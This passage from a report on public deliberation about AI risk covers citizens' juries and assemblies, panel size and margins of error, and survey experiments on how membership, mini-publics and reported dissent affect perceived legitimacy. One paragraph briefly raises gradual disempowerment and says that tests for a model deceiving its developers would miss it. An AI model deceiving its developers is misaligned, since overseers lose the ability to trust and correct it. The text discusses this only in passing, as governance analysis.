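Citizens in these exercises rarely named a danger that specialists had overlooked, but they differed from specialists in how much importance they gave each one. The best example is overreliance, the subject of the top statement in the OpenAI exercise. MIT's 2025 expert panel also had overreliance on its list, grouped with unsafe use, but ranked the pair low for severity. The citizens had noticed overreliance in their own habits, so they had some relevant experience even if they knew little about how a language model works.

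The environment stood out among the Belgian citizens' concerns, but Bengio and his colleagues dropped it from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The public and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed do agree that misinformation is one of the more pressing problems.

One participant in the OpenAI discussion raised a form of loss of control that expert panels discuss less. This person worried that AI would eventually make better decisions than people, and that governments and everybody else would come to rely on it: "maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot". This could happen without any AI resisting being switched off. Researchers have written about this kind of gradual disempowerment, but tests of whether a model deceives its developers would not detect it.

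Much of what the citizens produced concerned values, and here they had the strongest claim to be heard. Two British citizens' juries, held in Coventry and Manchester in 2019, show that the method can work well on such questions. Researchers and the data protection regulator asked the jurors to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much. An engineer can measure how much accuracy a system loses when it has to explain its decisions, but has no better claim than a juror to say whether the loss is acceptable. The regulator drew on the juries' findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

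None of the exercises described here asked citizens how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. An expert panel cannot answer that for them, but the question would suit a citizens' assembly well, provided the briefing gave the full range of experts' estimates and not just the median.

### Small groups and persuasive speakers

Whether a panel is too small depends on what it claims. The margin of error in the table is calculated for a view that half the population holds and a perfectly random draw, which no organiser achieves.

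| Members | Margin of error | Chance of no member from a 5% minority | Chance of no member from a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | ±30 points | 57% | 90% |
| 40 | ±15 points | 13% | 67% |
| 60 | ±13 points | 5% | 55% |
| 202 | ±7 points | under 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | practically zero | under 0.01% |

Even if 60 per cent of a 40-member panel support a proposal, most of the country may not. The panel's reasons can still be valuable, because an argument is no weaker when few people make it. The last column of the table is more worrying for a small group. In CIP's exercise, a visually impaired participant said they depended heavily on AI but wanted companies to develop it ethically. A panel of eleven would probably include no one in that position. An organiser can reserve places for people with a special stake, but this makes the group less representative.

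Members of a larger panel also learn from the same speakers, so their opinions may move together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how far one event can move people. It reports survey responses from the audience at a Harvard University talk about the danger of AI, which was followed by a two-sided conversation. Before the event, the median respondent put the probability of an existential risk from unimpeded AI development at 50 per cent. Afterwards the median was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent of respondents thought the matter should be a global priority.

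The audience had chosen to come and was far more worried than most AI researchers even before the talk, so the figures are weak evidence about the public. But the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, and a citizens' panel consists largely of such people. The well-informed sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates.

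People who learn something important ought to change their minds, so a big change of opinion is not evidence of manipulation. But an observer cannot tell from the change alone whether good evidence or a persuasive speaker caused it. A balanced set of witnesses helps, and so does letting panel members call their own, as in Denmark. A more rigorous organiser could divide the panel at random, have the halves hear different speakers or the same speakers in a different order, and compare the results. If the halves disagreed strongly, readers would have reason not to trust either result very much.

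CIP's ranking exercise avoided the problem by not briefing participants, but they then had to rely on what they already knew. Organisers who want an informed opinion have to accept some dependence on experts.

### From advice to decisions

Several of these panels had little effect because nobody had to respond to them or because they reported too late. These are faults in how officials use the method, and some panels did influence policy. After Denmark's first consensus conference, on gene technology, parliament declined to fund research on genetically modified animals under its biotechnology programme, as the citizens had advised.

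More recently, according to Participedia, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs planned to use "alignment assemblies" to explore what specialists and the public wanted from generative AI. In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss fraud and false information, including deepfake advertisements. Participants supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities, and a law passed that July required it. The law might have passed anyway, since few voters oppose action against fraud. The best-known accounts also come from Audrey Tang, who was the minister at the time. But the assembly took place before the decision, and the officials who organised it could act on the result.

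A growing number of proposals would give AI assemblies a firmer place in politics. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Ireland has more experience with assemblies than most countries, having held one on abortion before its 2018 referendum. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports researchers' call for a permanent assembly in Britain. A permanent assembly could respond to new models faster than one that has to find a budget and members each time, but its members would need replacing regularly so that they don't become specialists.

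### Beyond the rich countries

The company forums have reached some people whom European panels cannot, including participants in Brazil and India. Online deliberation makes this affordable, but it favours people with a reliable internet connection and several free hours, so a sample drawn from India may include few farm labourers or informal workers. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also runs an international series called Global Dialogues and devoted a round to AI agents in 2025, as it announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

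The broadest collection of such work is a case book that appeared in July 2026. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) describes it as covering more than 80 public exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The average is about 2,500 people per exercise, so most participants must have taken part in large surveys or online consultations rather than in small groups that met for days. Susan Oman, one of the editors, had argued in an earlier review that evidence about public opinion on AI inadequately represents the people AI harms most. Including many countries does not solve this if the participants in each are mostly urban and well educated.

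The case book supports a proposal for a "citizens' track" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls for "docking points" at which international meetings would have to hear and consider the results of deliberations around the world. Supporters launched the proposal at a side event in July and are aiming for the AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Well-documented deliberations in Kampala or Dhaka would also give the UN's scientific panel evidence that it cannot itself commission.

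Davies goes further, claiming that inclusive processes build "deep public legitimacy" and overcome geopolitical and corporate gridlock. The claim about gridlock is hard to reconcile with the Belgian and British panels. Case studies of participants cannot establish the claim about public legitimacy, because almost none of the people who would have to accept an assembly's advice on AI took part in it.

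## Experiments on whether a panel's membership changes public acceptance

Survey experiments can test Davies's claim that inclusive processes build legitimacy among the wider public. In these experiments, political scientists vary one feature of a decision-making body at a time and measure its perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the body and its decisions. Most of the experiments concern councils, parliaments and citizens' assemblies, so applying their results to panels on AI takes some guesswork.

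### How the experiments work

Respondents usually give their own opinion on a policy, then read a short, invented account of how a panel decided on it. The researchers write several versions that differ only in the feature they are studying, such as how many women sat on the panel, and randomly assign one to each respondent. Respondents then rate how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the decision. Because the versions are assigned at random, if one large group gives clearly higher ratings than another, the difference in the text is almost certainly the cause.

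These experiments are much better evidence of cause than a poll, in which people who trust a panel may simply be more trusting in general. But respondents judge an invented body minutes after reading about it, whereas most citizens never learn such details about real ones, and few could name a member of the UN's AI panel. Even then, in an Irish experiment with 1,308 respondents, only 67 per cent correctly recalled which version they had read, though most of the mistakes were small. Respondents also only have to say that they accept a decision, not obey it or pay for it.

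Nor can the ratings show whether a body deserves acceptance, since readers may simply like its reassuring name.

### Women on the committee

*All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) describes an experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read a newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing the legislature's policy on sexual harassment. The committee was either all male or balanced between men and women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties.

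Men and women, Republicans and Democrats all rated the process as fairer when the committee was balanced. They also trusted the institution more and were more willing to accept the decision, whichever way it went. The results were similar for a separate group that read about penalties for mistreating farm animals, a subject in which women have no special stake.

Opinions of the harassment decision itself depended more on its content. Gender balance made no difference when the committee raised the penalties. When it lowered them, respondents, especially men, considered the decision more legitimate if women had taken part. The full article, *All Male Panels?*, concludes that women's equal presence legitimises decisions that go against women's interests.

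This reaction can be reasonable, because a reader who learns that the women on a committee agreed to lower the penalties for harassment may suspect that the arguments were good. But the researchers varied who sat on the committee, not how much influence the women had, so respondents were giving credit for the women's presence alone. The organiser of an AI panel could exploit this by inviting a trade unionist or a well-known critic and then ignoring them. Metzinger's signature similarly lent credibility to the European guidelines, even though his red lines had been dropped from them.

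*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, by Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, extended the work to local councils, with over 17,000 respondents in 12 democracies. In the Electoral Reform Society's *Voters prefer decisions made by panels balanced between men and women*, the researchers report that people rated a council balanced by quota as slightly less fair than one balanced without a quota, but much fairer than an all-male council. Critics say quotas undermine an institution's legitimacy, so this is mildly encouraging for the UN panel, whose members Guterres had to balance by gender and region.

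Elected councillors are only loosely comparable to expert panels, because voters elect councillors to represent them but expect experts to have relevant knowledge. International fact-finding missions are a closer match because their job is to establish facts, and people also rate them as less legitimate when they under-represent groups such as women or ethnic minorities. Even so, the effect may not be the same size for a panel of computer scientists.

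Experts' financial interests may matter more than their gender. In survey research on economics papers, a conflict of interest reduced trust in a paper's conclusions by 30 per cent on average. Trust fell further when the conflict involved a private company rather than a public body, and restricted access to the data also lowered it considerably. Evaluators have both problems when AI companies choose them and can redact their reports. If readers treat these evaluators as they treat economists, a balanced team will not make up for the lost trust.

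### Telling people that citizens took part

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested the effect of mini-publics. Its 1,309 Irish respondents read about a proposed basic income of €200 a week. The researchers always made the final decision go against the respondent's opinion, because people who get their way tend to call any process fair.

A third of the respondents read that no mini-public had taken part. Another third read that a mini-public had recommended what they wanted, but the final decision went against it. The rest read that a mini-public had recommended the opposite of what they wanted, and the final decision followed its advice. In each group, parliament made the final decision in half the cases and voters made it by referendum in the other half.

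| Change in the process | Effect on fairness (0–10 scale) | Effect on acceptance (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a mini-public whose advice prevails | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Adding a mini-public whose advice is overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Without a mini-public or a referendum, these losers gave average ratings of about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance. A mini-public whose advice prevailed raised the average fairness rating by 37 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, the typical respondent in that group would give a higher fairness rating than about 64 per cent of those who read about a process without a mini-public. The figure for acceptance would be about 59 per cent.

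Respondents were more accepting when the mini-public had disagreed with them than when it had agreed with them and been ignored. Perhaps ignoring a citizens' panel looks unfair, or perhaps some respondents doubted their own view after learning that people like themselves had studied the question and disagreed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the second has more to do with credibility than with fairness.

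Governments often overrule mini-publics. Germann and colleagues cite a count in which the French government rejected 53 per cent of its citizens' climate convention's recommendations and modified another 37 per cent. They found no sign that overruling a mini-public did more harm than never holding one, but van Dijk and Lefevere reported in 2023 that it could. Organisers who hope that a citizens' panel on AI will win public acceptance should therefore get a commitment from whoever makes the decision. The panels in Britain and Belgium had no such commitment.

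The experiment with 1,308 respondents, also in Ireland, comes closest to testing the effect of biased panel membership. It used the same policy and again presented every respondent with a decision they opposed. A mini-public that closely mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations. Over-representing either university graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent by 5 percentage points cut the gain in fairness roughly in half. Over-representing people who disagreed by 20 points eliminated the gain.

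In the earlier example of a conference with a 90 per cent rule, opponents made up 30 per cent of the field but only 5 per cent of attendees. That 25-point gap is larger than any in the Irish experiment. Readers may judge expert conferences less strictly because they don't claim to mirror the public. But opponents who learned of such a gap would have an obvious reason to reject the result.

### Liking the outcome matters more

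A series of 28 Swedish experiments compared the effect of how a decision is made with the effect of getting one's way. In some, respondents read about decisions such as banning religious symbols in schools. In others, researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The researchers varied who decided and how.

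In the 27 main experiments, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. Many of the experiments compared a direct vote by the people affected with a decision by experts or politicians, a sharp contrast that made a large effect of procedure more likely. Whether experts or politicians decided rarely made any difference. Most participants were teenagers, but the result was similar in the last experiment, which asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a proposed ban on begging. The outcome had a large effect on acceptance, and the choice between a referendum and a council vote had no significant effect.

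Part of the reason is that people judge a process partly by its result. Suppose a better procedure raises someone's fairness rating by one point, and each point of fairness raises acceptance by half a point. The procedure then adds half a point of acceptance. Getting the preferred outcome might also raise the fairness rating by one point, because winners think well of the process, and add another half point of acceptance directly. The total is one point, or twice as much. (These numbers are invented, but the Swedish researchers found both routes.)

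*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) also found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. The all-male panel study is consistent with this, since the effect of women's presence on opinions of the decision depended on what the committee decided.

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, analysed twelve experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants. In all twelve, participants rated a participatory process as fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. In Ireland, mini-publics mainly affected people with little trust in politicians, who are probably also the least inclined to believe a government-appointed panel on AI.

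It is less clear whether procedure helps when the stakes are high. In experiments in Switzerland and the United States, Earle and Siegrist varied whether experts let the public have a say before making a decision. This made no difference to people who considered the issue important. Germann and colleagues found no such pattern for mini-publics, but their study concerned a basic income, where the stakes are lower than in human extinction.

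A government may legitimately choose a policy because voters like it, but a panel that adjusts its estimate of a danger to please its readers is not doing its job. A panel's organisers can therefore properly use only its procedure, not its findings, to increase public acceptance, even if procedure has the weaker influence.

### Experiments on AI bodies

Experiments that vary the membership of an AI panel are hard to find. In the closest one, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national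 or international.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. As in Sweden, people cared more about what a body was trying to achieve than about who ran it, although a rule's aim is not quite the same as a favourable outcome.

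The averages also hide differences between countries. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to companies, but Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules. If these attitudes carry over to expert panels, the UN panel will have the most trouble winning acceptance in China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI.

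Surveys can measure how much people trust particular groups, but not what causes that trust. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports on surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Respondents also trusted AI scientists less than scientists in general, mainly because they worried about unintended consequences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises an older American survey that found low to moderate trust in governmental, corporate and mixed bodies to manage AI.

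*Conditional Values* (2026) argues that trust in technology companies, regulators and scientific experts is not interchangeable, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in government and in AI companies separately for the same reason. A company scientist who joins a government institute might therefore gain or lose the public's trust, and surveys like these cannot show which.

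Researchers have also tested AI as a tool for running deliberations. In a German experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*) found that people were less willing to join a discussion facilitated by AI than one facilitated by humans, and expected the AI-facilitated discussion to be worse. This suggests that using AI to make mini-publics cheaper could put people off, but it offers little evidence on who should assess AI's dangers.

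Three claims about AI panels are inferences from research on other subjects: that a balanced panel would seem fairer, that company ties would damage it, and that a citizens' panel would help if somebody acted on its advice. These inferences are reasonable because the effects appear across several countries and policies, but the size of the effects for AI is unknown.

### Disagreement in public

A panel that includes critics will have more dissent to report, and reporting it may reduce public support for policy. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied how sure scientists appeared to be about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent reduced support for policy, regardless of respondents' social and economic background. Other researchers have instead told people how many climate scientists agree that humans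 are warming the planet, hoping this would change their other beliefs too.

That message is true of climate change because nearly all the relevant scientists agree. A panel could not honestly say the same about loss of control over AI, where informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The direction of dissent may also matter. Sceptics of an environmental problem weaken the case for acting on it, whereas an AI expert who dissents because they think the panel is too relaxed about a risk might strengthen the case for regulation.

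Admitting uncertainty seems to do less damage than admitting disagreement. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that told a total of 5,780 participants how uncertain figures on subjects such as unemployment were. Trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice the same year found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities often had no effect or a positive one.

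This suggests that a panel should publish the range of its members' estimates, with the number of members at each end, rather than just write that "experts disagree". But a range also shows disagreement, and readers may react to it that way.

Experiments published in 2021 by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues provide the best evidence that openness can be worthwhile even when it reduces acceptance. They tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Telling people plainly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust. A vaccine's drawbacks differ from a split among experts, so a panel on AI can draw only cautious conclusions from these results.

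A fall in acceptance can be an improvement if people were overconfident before. Suppose 34 of a panel's 40 members consider a safeguard adequate and six do not. Readers who see only "the panel considers the safeguard adequate" may be more confident than the evidence justifies, and learning about the six could make their confidence more accurate. *Conditional Values* cites Busuioc and Maggetti's argument that institutions should aim for calibrated trust, which depends on how trustworthy they have shown themselves to be, rather than as much trust as possible.

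Readers may also make the opposite error, hearing of six dissenters and concluding that nobody knows anything. A panel can make this less likely by stating what the dissenters accept. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that experts who disagree deeply can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. Its example comes from Bengio's report, in which experts agree that people should judge the risks of open AI models by how much they add to existing risks, but disagree about how much that is.

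Before publishing, a panel could test how readers will react. It could show the same findings to randomly chosen groups, giving one group the full dissents, another only the number of dissenters, and a third neither, then ask each group what it believes and how much it trusts the panel. The panel should use the results to decide how to word its disagreements, but not whether to publish them.
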